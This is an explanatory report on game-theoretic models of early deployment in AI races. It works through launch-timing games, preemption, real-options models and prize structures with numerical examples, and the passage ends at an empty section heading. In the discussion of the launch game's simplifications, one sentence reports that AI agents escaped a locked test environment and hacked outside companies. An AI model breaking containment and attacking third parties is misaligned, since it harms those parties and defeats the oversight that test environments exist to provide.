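# Game-theoretic models of early deployment in races with fixed or declining rewards

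## What a model of early deployment must contain

A deployment race is a contest in which several developers work on the same risky technology and each decides when to release it. Development is the work of building a system, and deployment means releasing it so that it affects the world and earns a reward. Testing longer lowers a developer's chance of failure but increases the risk that a rival will release first. Deployment is early when it comes before the date a developer would choose if nobody could overtake it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to calculate how much earlier developers release because they fear being second.

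AI companies have shortened safety testing in some cases and delayed models for safety in others. In April 2025 City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving evaluators only days to test its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks in which the company delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance, while staff strengthened and tested the safeguards. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that in late September 2026 the company delayed a further version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Companies lose revenue and commercial advantage by waiting. Scripps News' *Anthropic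 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "costly delays", and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. The modeller needs numbers for what a company loses by delaying and how much danger the delay removes, but companies can seldom give either exactly, so the modeller has to assume them.

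### Games, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game has players, strategies and payoffs. A player is anyone whose choice affects the result. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player does in every situation that could come up. If a rival might launch in May, one strategy is "launch in June, but if the rival goes first, keep testing until December". "Launch in June" alone would be incomplete because it doesn't cover what to do if the rival launches first. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. When chance plays a part, modelers usually take the average, so a 60% chance of a reward of 1 counts as 0.6.

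A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. It is a prediction about where self-interested players could settle, and it can be a bad place. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each either test longer or release now, with these invented payoffs (A's first, B's second):

| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
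| **A releases now** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by releasing now whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 1 if B releases. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both get 2, although both would get 3 if both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI industry after more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a petition saying that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

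The game may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If the 4s are changed to 2.5, releasing while the other laboratory tests has a lower payoff than joint testing, and there are two equilibria, one where both test and one where both release. Each laboratory then wants to do what the other does, and the difficulty is trusting the other to test. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find both situations in one model of two firms whose research risks a disaster. When the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops too. The paper opens with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause, and answered "I think so." In a prisoner's dilemma, the self-interested answer is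 no. But his remark, made on a conference stage, did not commit him to anything, so it is weak evidence about the payoffs.

### What the modeller must decide

A model of early deployment has to specify much more than the two-by-two table does, including when players act and what they learn over time.

A model of early deployment needs players and an account of what they want. Firms don't want to lose a market. States may also dislike a rival's success for its own sake, so *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the degree of hostility between two states vary. The modeller must also decide whether a third party who isn't bound by the racers' choices can change the racers' payoffs.

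A model must also specify the players' possible moves and their timing. A player might choose a release date from a continuous range or choose between two periods, as in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026). A release may be final, or the developer may be able to withdraw it. The model must also specify which activity creates the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so a firm that stops development adds no further risk even if it keeps selling its existing products. Applying results from such a model to release dates requires a separate argument.

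A model must also specify the reward for each place. Choi and colleagues list reasons why the first firm to deploy may keep an advantage: its users supply data that improve the product, its own models speed up work on their successors, and customers find it costly to switch. Modellers have to assume the size of this advantage, and they represent it in different ways. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the winner of a race that ends safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and lies between 0 and 1. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams divide a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed, so a team working 1.5 times as fast as its only rival takes 60% of it.

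A model must also specify who bears the harm from a failure. The developer alone may lose its investment, or it may pay part of the damage as liability and leave the rest to the public. The damage may also reach every competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave all teams a payoff of zero after a disaster, as noted in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). This choice can change players' incentives to wait. If a rival's failure would ruin a player no matter what that player does, holding back offers no protection, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its case for premature deployment on this lack of protection.

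Finally, a model must specify whether the players see each other's every step or only the finished products. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys some time later. The longer that lag, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond, and the harder it is to keep both firms to a careful pace.

### The launch game

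The launch game is about the smallest game that has an answer to each of these questions. Its rules are as follows.

1. Two players test their systems from time 0 to time 1.
2. Each player may launch once, at any moment. A system launched at time t works with probability t: three times in ten at time 0.3, and always at time 1.
3. Both players see every launch, and its result, at once.
4. A player whose launch fails is out and gets nothing.
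5. The remaining player can finish testing, launch at time 1 and take what is left.
6. If both try to launch at the same instant, a fair coin decides who goes first, and the other may go on testing.

The leader deploys first, and the follower deploys after seeing that launch. The total reward is 1. If the leader's system works, the leader gets a share k and the follower, whose fully tested system also works, gets 1 − k. If the leader's system fails, the follower gets everything. This is a race with a fixed total reward because the payoffs add up to 1 no matter who deploys or when. When k = 1, the race is winner-takes-all, and the follower gets nothing if the leader's system works.

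If k = 0.8 and the leader launches at time 0.3, it gets 0.8 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so its expected payoff is 0.24 and the follower's is 0.76. If it launches at time 0.9 instead, the leader's expected payoff is 0.72 and the follower's is 0.28. In general, a launch at time t gives the leader an expected payoff of kt and the follower 1 − kt. Launching first is therefore worse than following near the start and better near the end, and each player knows that the other can make the same calculation.

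A player with no rival would test until time 1, since waiting has no downside and makes the launch more likely to work. Any launch before time 1 is therefore early deployment, and the launch date measures how early it is.

The launch game is a variant of the duel studied in game theory, in which two marksmen walk towards each other with one bullet each. Waiting gives a marksman a surer shot, but the other may fire first. *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (Alpern and Howard, 2017) describes a version in which the marksmen shoot at targets and the prize goes to whoever hits from the greatest distance, and suggests it as a model of a research tournament. That duel is silent, meaning that no player knows whether the others have fired. In a noisy duel, as *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions* (2007) defines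 it, each player knows everything the opponent has done so far. The launch game is noisy, but it differs from the usual duel because a follower can still earn something after the leader has succeeded.

Some of the launch game's simplifications are severe. Testing in the game harms nobody, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios. The game also assumes that a failed launch hurts only the player who made it, and that every stretch of testing adds the same amount of safety. There is reason to doubt the last assumption. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown in 2023 would have done little good, because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that matter, while an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the chance of success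 should rise slowly at first and faster later. Real tests also don't produce anything like t. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of attempts to talk the model into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but no accepted formula converts it into a probability that a launch will go well.

### Choosing a date and choosing a safety level

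The launch game is a date-choice model. Players decide when to deploy and can revise their plans as they watch each other. Much of the literature on AI races instead uses safety-level models, in which each player chooses once how much safety to trade for speed, and some mix of skill and luck then determines who wins.

A simple example in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how racing changes a player's chance of winning, but it includes no launch date. Each of two players picks a safety policy s between 0 and 1, where 1 is a moratorium and anything lower is racing; the paper sets racing at 0.85. Racing against a rival that pauses gives a boost B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ stands for technological uncertainty. If P is the player's chance of winning when both pause, racing alone raises it to P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B)). If the players are equal and σ is 0.15, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic,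 then B is 1 and the chance of winning rises from 50% to about 73%.

Such models are still relevant to early deployment, because a team that skips safety work finishes sooner. The link is clearest in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, where a race consists of a number of development steps and a team that ignores precautions moves s times as fast (here s is a speed, not a safety policy). If the race has 30 steps and s is 1.5, the careless team finishes in 20 rounds and the careful one in 30. The ten rounds saved correspond to the testing time that a player gives up by launching before time 1.

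A model in which each developer chooses its safety level once cannot capture how developers react to one another. In the launch game, a player who sees the leader fail can take the time to finish testing, but in a safety-level model that player has already cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh note that because developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and for all, questions of what they observe and how they coordinate over time do not arise. A safety-level model therefore suits commitments that a company makes early and out of its rivals' sight, such as how to divide its staff and computing power, while a date-choice model suits a nearly finished system awaiting a launch decision, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. A real delay can involve both kinds of choice. When Anthropic put off the early training of its next model by six weeks, it also used the time to move technical employees to safety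 and security projects, Scripps News reported.

### Where the models come from

The oldest of these models is the timing game, in which players choose only when to act. Alpern and Howard trace its first extensive study to the RAND Corporation between 1948 and 1952. Economists began modelling patent races around 1980. In the first models each firm made a single investment choice, but in later work by Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and by Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987), firms observed and responded to each other's progress. Timing games meanwhile split into two main types. In the war of attrition, which John Maynard Smith introduced in 1974, each player wants somebody else to move first. In the preemption game, which Fudenberg and Tirole analysed in 1985, each wants to move just before the others. Formal AI race models begin with Armstrong and colleagues in 2013. *To regulate or not* (2019)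 studied which safety habits spread through a population of developers, Stafford and colleagues (2022) let states wait and learn before deploying, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examined how information about rivals' capabilities affects the danger. Most other work on AI races dates from 2025 and 2026 and still draws on the older economics. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which divides the pressure to race into parts and estimates the size of each, names the patent-race papers as its foundation.

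## Working out when players will enter

The modeller finds the launch date by comparing two expected payoffs at every moment. L(t) is a player's expected payoff from launching first at time t, and F(t) is its expected payoff if the rival launches first at that time. Both depend on what the follower does afterwards, so the modeller works backwards from the last decision in the game to the first, a method called backward induction.

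### The launch date when the winner takes all

The follower makes the last decision in the launch game, and does best to finish testing if the leader fails. When the winner takes all (k = 1), a launch at time t is therefore worth t to the leader and 1 − t to the follower. These payoffs are equal at time 1/2. Before that, following is better (by 0.7 to 0.3 at time 0.3, for example), and after it, leading is better (by 0.9 to 0.1 at time 0.9).

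Suppose both players plan to launch at 0.9. A coin toss decides who goes first, so each expects the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5. A player who moves its launch to 0.89 raises its payoff to 0.89 and leaves the rival with 0.11. The rival would then do better to launch at 0.88, and the players keep undercutting each other in this way until the date reaches 1/2. The undercutting stops there because launching at 0.49 yields 0.49, while letting the rival go first at 1/2 yields 0.5.

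Each player's full strategy is to launch at 1/2 if nobody has launched, to launch at once if that moment has passed, and to test until time 1 if the rival goes first and fails. Nobody misses the launch date in equilibrium, but the instruction for a missed date still matters because a player has reason to fear a rival's launch only if the rival would go ahead. At 0.7 the rival would, since trying to launch gives a player 0.5 on average, because of the coin, and holding back gives it 0.3. The equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, which means that the players' plans remain best replies even in situations that the plans would never produce.

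Planning to launch at 1/2 is also safe against a rival who reasons badly. The player expects 0.5 if the rival plans to launch later, and more than 0.5 if the rival launches earlier. Since the payoffs add up to 1, neither player can expect more than 0.5 against an opponent who follows this plan.

A lone developer would wait until time 1 and never fail. With one equally fast rival, the launch happens at time 1/2 and fails half the time. This doesn't lower the players' expected payoffs, because each would also expect 0.5 if both waited until time 1 and a coin toss decided the winner. They would therefore gain nothing from an agreement to test longer, and any case for one has to rest on harm that this version of the game leaves out.

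### Dates fixed in advance and dates that can change

The economics of timing games developed around a milder problem, which is when to adopt a new technology that is sure to work but gets cheaper with time. In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) considered two identical firms that learn of a cost-cutting innovation. The first to adopt it earns substantial profits at the other's expense, but waiting makes the equipment cheaper. Each firm chooses its adoption date at the start and cannot revise it.

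In an invented example, the market lasts ten years and the interest rate is zero. Each firm earns $4 million a year while neither has adopted. When only one has adopted, it earns $12 million a year and the other earns $1 million. Once both have adopted, each earns $5 million a year. Adopting in year t costs (10 − t)² million dollars, so the cost falls from $100 million at the start to $16 million in year 6 and $4 million in year 8.

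A firm should adopt when waiting another year would cost it as much in profit as it would save on the price. The first adopter gains $8 million a year (12 − 4), so its best date is year 6, when the price is falling at that rate. The second gains only $4 million a year (5 − 1), so its best date is year 8. These two dates form a Nash equilibrium, in which the leader earns $42 million over the ten years and the follower $32 million, so identical firms adopt at different times. In a companion paper, *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology*, Reinganum (1981) attributed this spread purely to strategic behaviour, since the firms are equally well informed and know exactly what the innovation is worth.

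The follower would rather have the leader's $42 million, but it cannot get that by choosing a date just before year 6, because its rival is committed to adopting in year 6 regardless. The follower would pay nearly $16 million to lead for only a moment and end up with about $28 million, less than it earns by following.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) assumes that firms can watch each other and change their plans. Suppose one firm adopts just before year 6, when its rival had planned to adopt. The rival can no longer be first, so adopting is now worth only $4 million a year to it. The price is still falling by more than that each year, so the rival waits until year 8. The first firm therefore has the market to itself for two years and earns about $42 million. Both firms know that undercutting the other in this way is profitable.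 The table gives the payoffs for several dates of first adoption, with the follower always adopting in year 8.

| First adoption | Leader earns ($m) | Follower earns ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 14 |
| Year 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Year 3 | 33 | 23 |
| Year 6 | 42 | 32 |

As in the launch game, whenever the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's, one of the firms wants to move slightly earlier. This continues until year 1, when the payoffs are equal. Fudenberg and Tirole call the result rent equalisation; economists use "rent" to mean profit above what a firm needs to take part. Together the firms earn $34 million instead of $74 million. Being able to postpone helps a firm whose rival has just moved first, but it also gives the rival a longer lead, which makes moving first more tempting.

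Which model fits a given race depends on how quickly a developer can see a rival's launch and change its own plans. Hoppe (2002) points out in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* that fixing the dates at the start is equivalent to assuming that news of a rival's move never arrives. Firms may also be able to choose whether to commit to a date. The economist Chia-Hung Sun studied games in which they make this choice, and in one version they end up playing the game with commitment in equilibrium.

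Fudenberg and Tirole found that firms can avoid the race and adopt late together if the gain from going first is small enough. In the example, joint adoption is most profitable halfway through year 10 (t = 9.5), when it earns each firm $40.25 million. If the leader's profit is $12 million a year, this arrangement fails because a firm that breaks away and adopts first in year 6 earns $42 million. If the leader's profit is only $10 million a year, breaking away earns at most $39 million, so neither firm is tempted. But there is still an equilibrium in which each firm expects the other to move early, the first adoption comes in year 3, and each earns $23 million. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, identified further equilibria between these two, in which the firms plan to adopt late together but each believes that the other may break away at any moment with a small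 probability.

*A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) still treats Fudenberg and Tirole's paper as the canonical model of preemption. Adoption always works in that model, which is an important gap when it is applied to risky technologies. In the launch game, an early launch is more likely to fail, and the follower profits from the failure. The launch game's payoffs therefore always add up to 1, while adopters in Fudenberg and Tirole's model lose part of their profits by buying too soon.

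### When nobody knows what the prize will be worth

Firms often cannot tell how valuable a technology will be. This gives them a reason to wait even when investing now would be profitable on average, because a firm that waits can still decide not to invest if the value falls. Economists call the opportunity to invest later a real option, by analogy with the financial contract that gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price.

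*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models a winner-takes-all race between two firms for a patent whose value moves up and down at random. Either firm can start research at any time for a fixed, unrecoverable cost, and from then on it has a constant chance per year of making the discovery. Each firm chooses a trigger value rather than a date, and starts research once the patent is worth that much.

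Weeds's formulas can be used to calculate the patent value at which each firm invests. This example assumes an interest rate of 4%, a discovery rate of 8% a year, and a patent value with no upward trend and a volatility of 20% a year. A lone firm would break even if it invested when the patent was worth 1.5 times the cost of the project, but its best policy is to wait until the patent is worth 3 times the cost. With two firms, the leader invests at about 1.7 times the cost and the follower at 3.75 times. The threat of preemption removes most of the leader's delay that uncertainty would otherwise justify.

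For other parameter values, both firms may wait longer than a lone firm would. Once the leader starts its project, the follower gains less from joining the race, because the leader may win first, but also less from waiting, because the patent may soon be gone. The second effect makes the follower respond sooner, which shortens the leader's time alone. A firm that foresees a quick response may prefer not to start the race. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the course until somebody begins the sprint. In her numerical results, joint delay is more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, when discovery is less likely in any one year, and when the interest rate is higher. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the race is also a possible equilibrium. Weeds argues that the firms will settle on joint delay because both do better, which assumes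 that each is fairly confident the other will wait.

When competing firms both delay, their timing can still be inefficient. If the two firms in Weeds's model planned their research together, they would start one project fairly early and add the other later. In the joint-delay equilibrium, competing firms start both at once, which is too late for the first project and too early for the second.

Expected progress can also reverse the incentive to lead. In *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (2003), where new technologies keep appearing, the outcomes range from preemption to equilibria in which the second mover does better. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) describes a model in which each firm can invest only once and a better technology will arrive at an unknown date. If the better technology is unlikely to arrive soon, the firms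 race to adopt the current one. If it is more likely to, the leader adopts the current technology and the follower waits for the better one. If it is more likely still, the follower's later advantage outweighs the leader's temporary monopoly, and the preemption game becomes a war of attrition in which each firm wants the other to go first. When the better technology is expected very soon, both firms ignore the current one and race to adopt its successor.

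In May 2026, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applied the real-options race model to artificial general intelligence by adding the risk of a disaster that harms both players.

### Unequal players

So far the players have been equally fast. Suppose instead that one player tests at half the other's speed, so that at time t the faster system works with probability t and the slower one with probability t/2. The slower player finishes testing at time 2, so if its rival launches and fails, the game must let it continue testing until then.

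The faster player gets t by leading and 1 − t/2 by following, since 1 − t/2 is the probability that the slower player's system fails if it leads. The faster player therefore prefers to lead after t = 2/3. The slower player gets t/2 by leading and 1 − t by following, so it also prefers to lead after t = 2/3. The dates match because each player prefers to lead once the two chances of success, t and t/2, add up to more than 1. In the winner-takes-all launch game, the first launch therefore comes when the two chances add up to exactly 1.

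| Slower player's speed | First launch | Slower system's chance of working at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.09 |

A player that is far behind puts little pressure on the faster player to launch early, because its own launch would probably fail. The faster player can let it try and keep testing. As the slower player catches up, its launch becomes more likely to succeed, so the faster player has to launch sooner. The same rule applies to a rival that is equally fast but started late. If the rival began testing 0.2 later, the two players' chances of success add up to 1 at time 0.6.

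When one player is half as fast as the other, the faster player expects a payoff of 2/3 and the slower one 1/3. Each is still indifferent between leading and following at the launch date, so the model does not determine who launches first. This matters for safety because at that date, time 2/3, the faster player's launch would fail one time in three and the slower player's two times in three. If both try to launch at once and a coin toss decides who goes first, the first launch fails half the time, as it did between equally fast players. The later date makes the first launch safer only if the faster player, whose system is better tested, is the one to launch.

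In the real-options models, the effect of a handicap changes less smoothly with its size. Huisman and colleagues gave one of two established firms a higher cost of investing. If the handicap is large, the weaker firm has no wish to lead, and the stronger firm picks its date as if only it could invest. If the handicap is moderate, the stronger firm must invest before the weaker one would find leading worthwhile. With almost equal costs, the two may wait and invest together. For one set of figures in the paper, its formulas put the boundaries between these cases at cost differences of about 12% and 22%, so a rise in the weaker firm's cost disadvantage from 5% to 15% would start a race. Within the racing range, the weaker firm can even gain from a rise in its own costs, because its rival is less threatened and waits longer to disturb the old market. The slower player in the launch game gets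 no such benefit, because the prize is fixed and whatever it loses goes to the other player.

In some races, a close laggard puts no pressure on the leader. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found conditions under which a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can preempt its rivals and turn the race into a monopoly. The result depends on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader. In the launch game, a laggard always has some chance of winning, because the leader's system may fail. To estimate how much a second laboratory hurries the first, a modeller therefore needs to work out what the second could still win after falling behind.

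### Ties, withdrawals and hidden progress

The method depends on what happens when two players move at the same instant. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, simultaneous early adoption is the worst outcome for both firms, and each wants to adopt only if the other doesn't. Continuous time has no "next moment" in which to try again. To handle this, they invented a new kind of randomised strategy. Steg checked their solution by allowing adoption only on a grid of dates, and found that the symmetric equilibrium approaches theirs as the gaps between dates shrink.

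The launch game uses a coin toss instead, as do Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*. This is harmless when the race starts early, because leading and following are worth the same when the launch comes. It matters if the race is already past that point when the players start. Huisman and colleagues give an example in which investing alone is worth 39.05, following 27.95 and investing together 14.29. Without a coin, each firm invests with probability 0.45 at each attempt, they invest together more than a quarter of the time, and each can expect no more than the follower's 27.95. A coin toss would raise that to 33.5. Huisman and colleagues cite a defence of the coin toss from the computer industry, which holds only if the firms announce one at a time. Two firms planning announcements at the same trade fair hold their press conferences one after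 the other, so the later firm can still change its mind.

The models also treat a launch as final. Suppose that a player whose launch fails could return to testing and still have an even chance of the prize. Launching at time t would then be worth t + (1 − t)/2, and following only (1 − t)/2. Leading would be better at every date after 0, so players would undercut each other until they launched at the start, when no system works. Easy second chances can therefore make a race worse. Splitting the commitment into stages may have the opposite effect. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler cite work by Mills (1988) in which firms must invest in steps separated in time. A firm then has to invest to make a threat to preempt, and the firms can keep profits almost as high as a monopolist's.

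Finally, the players must know how far along their rival is. The launch date of 1/2 comes from a model in which each of the two players can calculate the other's chance of success. Gorno and Iachan (2019), in *Competitive Real Options Under Private Information*, studied a race to market in which each firm sees only its own progress. Each firm then faces a continuing risk of defeat instead of a date to undercut, and this risk makes it less patient, just as a higher interest rate would. The risk changes over time. If a rival has a head start, a firm should be most aggressive in the opening months. If those months pass without a launch, the firm learns that the rival was probably never very close, and it can wait longer.

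## Choosing a fixed or a declining reward

The launch dates calculated so far are for races in which the winner takes all. To model any other reward, the modeller has to decide whether the total paid to all the players depends on what they do, and whether each player's share depends on its place in the order of entry or on the date it enters.

These questions are easy to confuse. A reward may decline because a rival got there first or because the market is fading, and the two causes have different remedies. Rushed products can shrink the whole market, so the total reward can change even though market shares always add up to 100%. The table shows the main combinations.

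| Reward rule | Is the total fixed? | What sets a player's part? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of a fixed total | Yes | Neither order nor date |
| Winner-takes-all | Yes | Order |
| Fixed total split by order, such as 75% and 25% | Yes | Order |
| First prize of 1 and a smaller second prize | No, a second success adds to it | Order |
| Total that shrinks with time | No, delay reduces it | Date, and also order if the split is unequal |

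A simple way to answer the first question is to add up the payoffs in several possible outcomes. Two experiments on AI races, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), use the same payoffs for each round. Two careful companies earn 1 each, and two careless ones earn 2 each. If only one is careless, it earns 2.4 and the careful one earns 0.6. The totals are 2, 4 and 3, so the total payoff isn't fixed. These figures fit a fixed market worth 4 per round, which the companies divide in proportion to their speed, with each careful company paying 1 for its safety work. On that reading, the total payoff changes only because spending on safety does.

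A fixed prize can also be worth more per round when a team wins it sooner. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* gives a final prize to the first team to finish and averages it over the length of the race. Suppose the prize is 60, a careful team needs 30 rounds and a careless one needs 20. Two careful teams tie and get 30 each, or 1 per round. A careless team that beats a careful one gets 60 in 20 rounds, or 3 per round, so the two teams' combined income per round rises from 2 to 3.

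### The general launch date

Suppose that in the launch game the first working system earns a, a second working system earns b, and a system that works after the leader's has failed earns W. The leader launches at time t and expects at. The follower gets b if the leader's system works and W if it doesn't, so it expects bt + W(1 − t). The players undercut each other, as before, until leading and following are worth the same:

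at = bt + W(1 − t), which gives t* = W / (W + a − b).

With a fixed total of 1, a is the leader's share k, b is 1 − k, and W is 1, so the launch date t* is 1/(2k). An equal split (k = 0.5) gives a launch date of 1, when testing is complete. A leader's share of 0.75 gives 0.67, and winner-takes-all gives 0.5. If the first prize is 1 whatever happens later and the second prize is r, the launch date is 1/(2 − r). A second prize of 0.5 gives 0.67, the same date as a fixed total split 75 to 25.

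The two dates match because the difference between first and second place, a − b, is 0.5 in both races. The players hurry because second place is worth less than first, not because the total is fixed, and they hurry more as the gap grows. The overall size of the prize doesn't matter, since multiplying all three rewards by ten leaves t* unchanged. In this game, two firms don't rush for a trillion-dollar market that they will split evenly, but they halve their testing time for a small market that goes entirely to one of them.

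The gap between first and second place can come from hostility as well as money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes a race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which enmity, a number from 0 to 1, measures how bad a team finds a rival's victory. At 0 the team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it finds the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the launch game used the same scale, enmity e would make second place worth 1 − e and the launch date 1/(1 + e). Two hostile states could therefore rush even if they shared the economic benefits equally.

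The reward W has the opposite effect. Waiting is worthwhile partly because the leader may fail and leave the market open. If a public failure drives away half the customers, W falls from 1 to 0.5, and the winner-takes-all launch date falls from 0.5 to 0.33. If the leader's failure destroys the prize, W is 0 and each player tries to launch before the other, which pushes the launch date to 0. The final prize of 100 in *Humans Are More Diverse* also disappears if the winner suffers a setback. A modeller who copies only the first and second prizes from such a game would get the wrong launch date.

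### Evidence from a different kind of race

The launch game lets each player observe its rival fully, and the result might depend on that. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, reach the same conclusion about the gap with players who see nothing of each other until the race is over. In their model, two scientists who may be working on the same problem each decide how long to let the work mature before publishing. More time improves the quality, with diminishing returns, but raises the risk that the other will publish first. The first to publish gets a larger share of the credit, and neither knows when the other began.

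A scientist in this model publishes once the quality of the work is growing no faster than a certain rate:

rate = i + g(A − B) / (D(2A − g(A − B))).

Here A and B are the rewards for first and second place, i is the interest rate, g is the probability that there is a rival, and D is the longest head start either could have. The second term is the pressure from the race. It is zero when A equals B, and it grows as the rewards become more unequal, as a rival becomes more likely, and as the longest possible head start gets shorter.

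In an invented example, the interest rate is 10% a year, the rival certainly exists, and neither scientist has a head start of more than a year. After m years, the work has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−m) of its full quality. If first and second place are worth the same, each scientist works for 2.4 years and reaches 91% of full quality. If second place is worth half as much as first, each stops after 1.2 years, at 70%. If second place is worth nothing, each stops after about eight months, at 48%.

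The importance of the problem affects the result indirectly, although it does not appear in the formula, just as the size of the prize does not appear in the formula for t*. Scientists invest more in starting a project that promises more credit, which makes a rival more likely and so shortens the time spent on the work. Hill and Stein therefore predict that the most important projects will be the most rushed. Similarly, the launch game takes its two players as given, but a larger prize could attract more developers or better-funded ones, even though it doesn't make two existing players launch sooner.

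Modellers disagree about how big the gap between the first and second movers' payoffs is in AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets the second mover's payoff at about zero, on the grounds that the first developer of artificial general intelligence would gain dominant capabilities in every field, including research and the military. This forecast concerns one very powerful technology and gives little guidance on releasing an ordinary chatbot, whose users can switch to a competitor. Hill and Stein allow for a positive second prize, partly because empirical work on scientific races finds that the losers still get some credit.

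### Who pays for the rush

Two races can have the same launch date but differ in who loses by launching then. The last column of the table gives each player's expected payoff if both tested until time 1 and a coin toss decided who launched first.

| First prize | Second prize | Launch date | Chance that the first launch fails | Each expects | Each would expect at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
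| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

When the players split a fixed total, whether or not the winner takes all, they lose nothing as a group by rushing, because a failed launch only moves the reward from the leader to the follower. Any harm from the failure falls on other people, such as customers or bystanders. If each failed launch did damage worth 3 to the public, the winner-takes-all race would cause expected damage of 1.5 to people who have no say in the launch date.

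When the first prize is 1 and the second is 0.5, the racers themselves bear some of the loss from launching early. Together they earn 1.5 if the leader's system works but only 1 if it fails. A launch at time 0.67 fails one time in three, so they lose a third of 0.5 on average, or about 0.08 each, and each expects 0.67 instead of 0.75. Each would give up as much as 0.08 for an agreement to finish testing. The agreement would have to be enforced, though, because a player who broke it and launched at 0.99 would expect 0.99.

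The racers' loss is largest, at almost 0.09 each, when the second prize is about 0.6. They lose nothing if the second prize is 0, because a second success then adds nothing to the total, or if it equals the first prize, because then nobody rushes. The racers therefore have the strongest joint interest in slowing down when second place is worth something but clearly less than first. They rush the most under winner-takes-all, where the public's risk is greatest but the racers have no joint interest in waiting.

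The cost can also fall on later researchers in the same field. Hill and Stein studied biologists who race to determine the shapes of proteins, and found that later teams usually recovered most of the quality the first team had given up, but generally had to run a whole new experiment to do so. Hill and Stein estimated that improving rushed work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A slower first team could have avoided much of this expense, but it would have risked losing the credit, and the savings would have gone to others.

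Whether the total reward is fixed depends on what the players are competing for. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor who reviewed an early version of Hill and Stein's paper for Jotwell, thought the total amount of scientific credit was plausibly fixed, so giving more to the second team would leave less for the first. A government, however, can pay the second team without taking money from the first. In the launch game, shifting credit and adding money would both delay the launch by narrowing the gap between the two teams' rewards, but only shifting credit would leave their total reward unchanged.

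### Rewards that fall with the date

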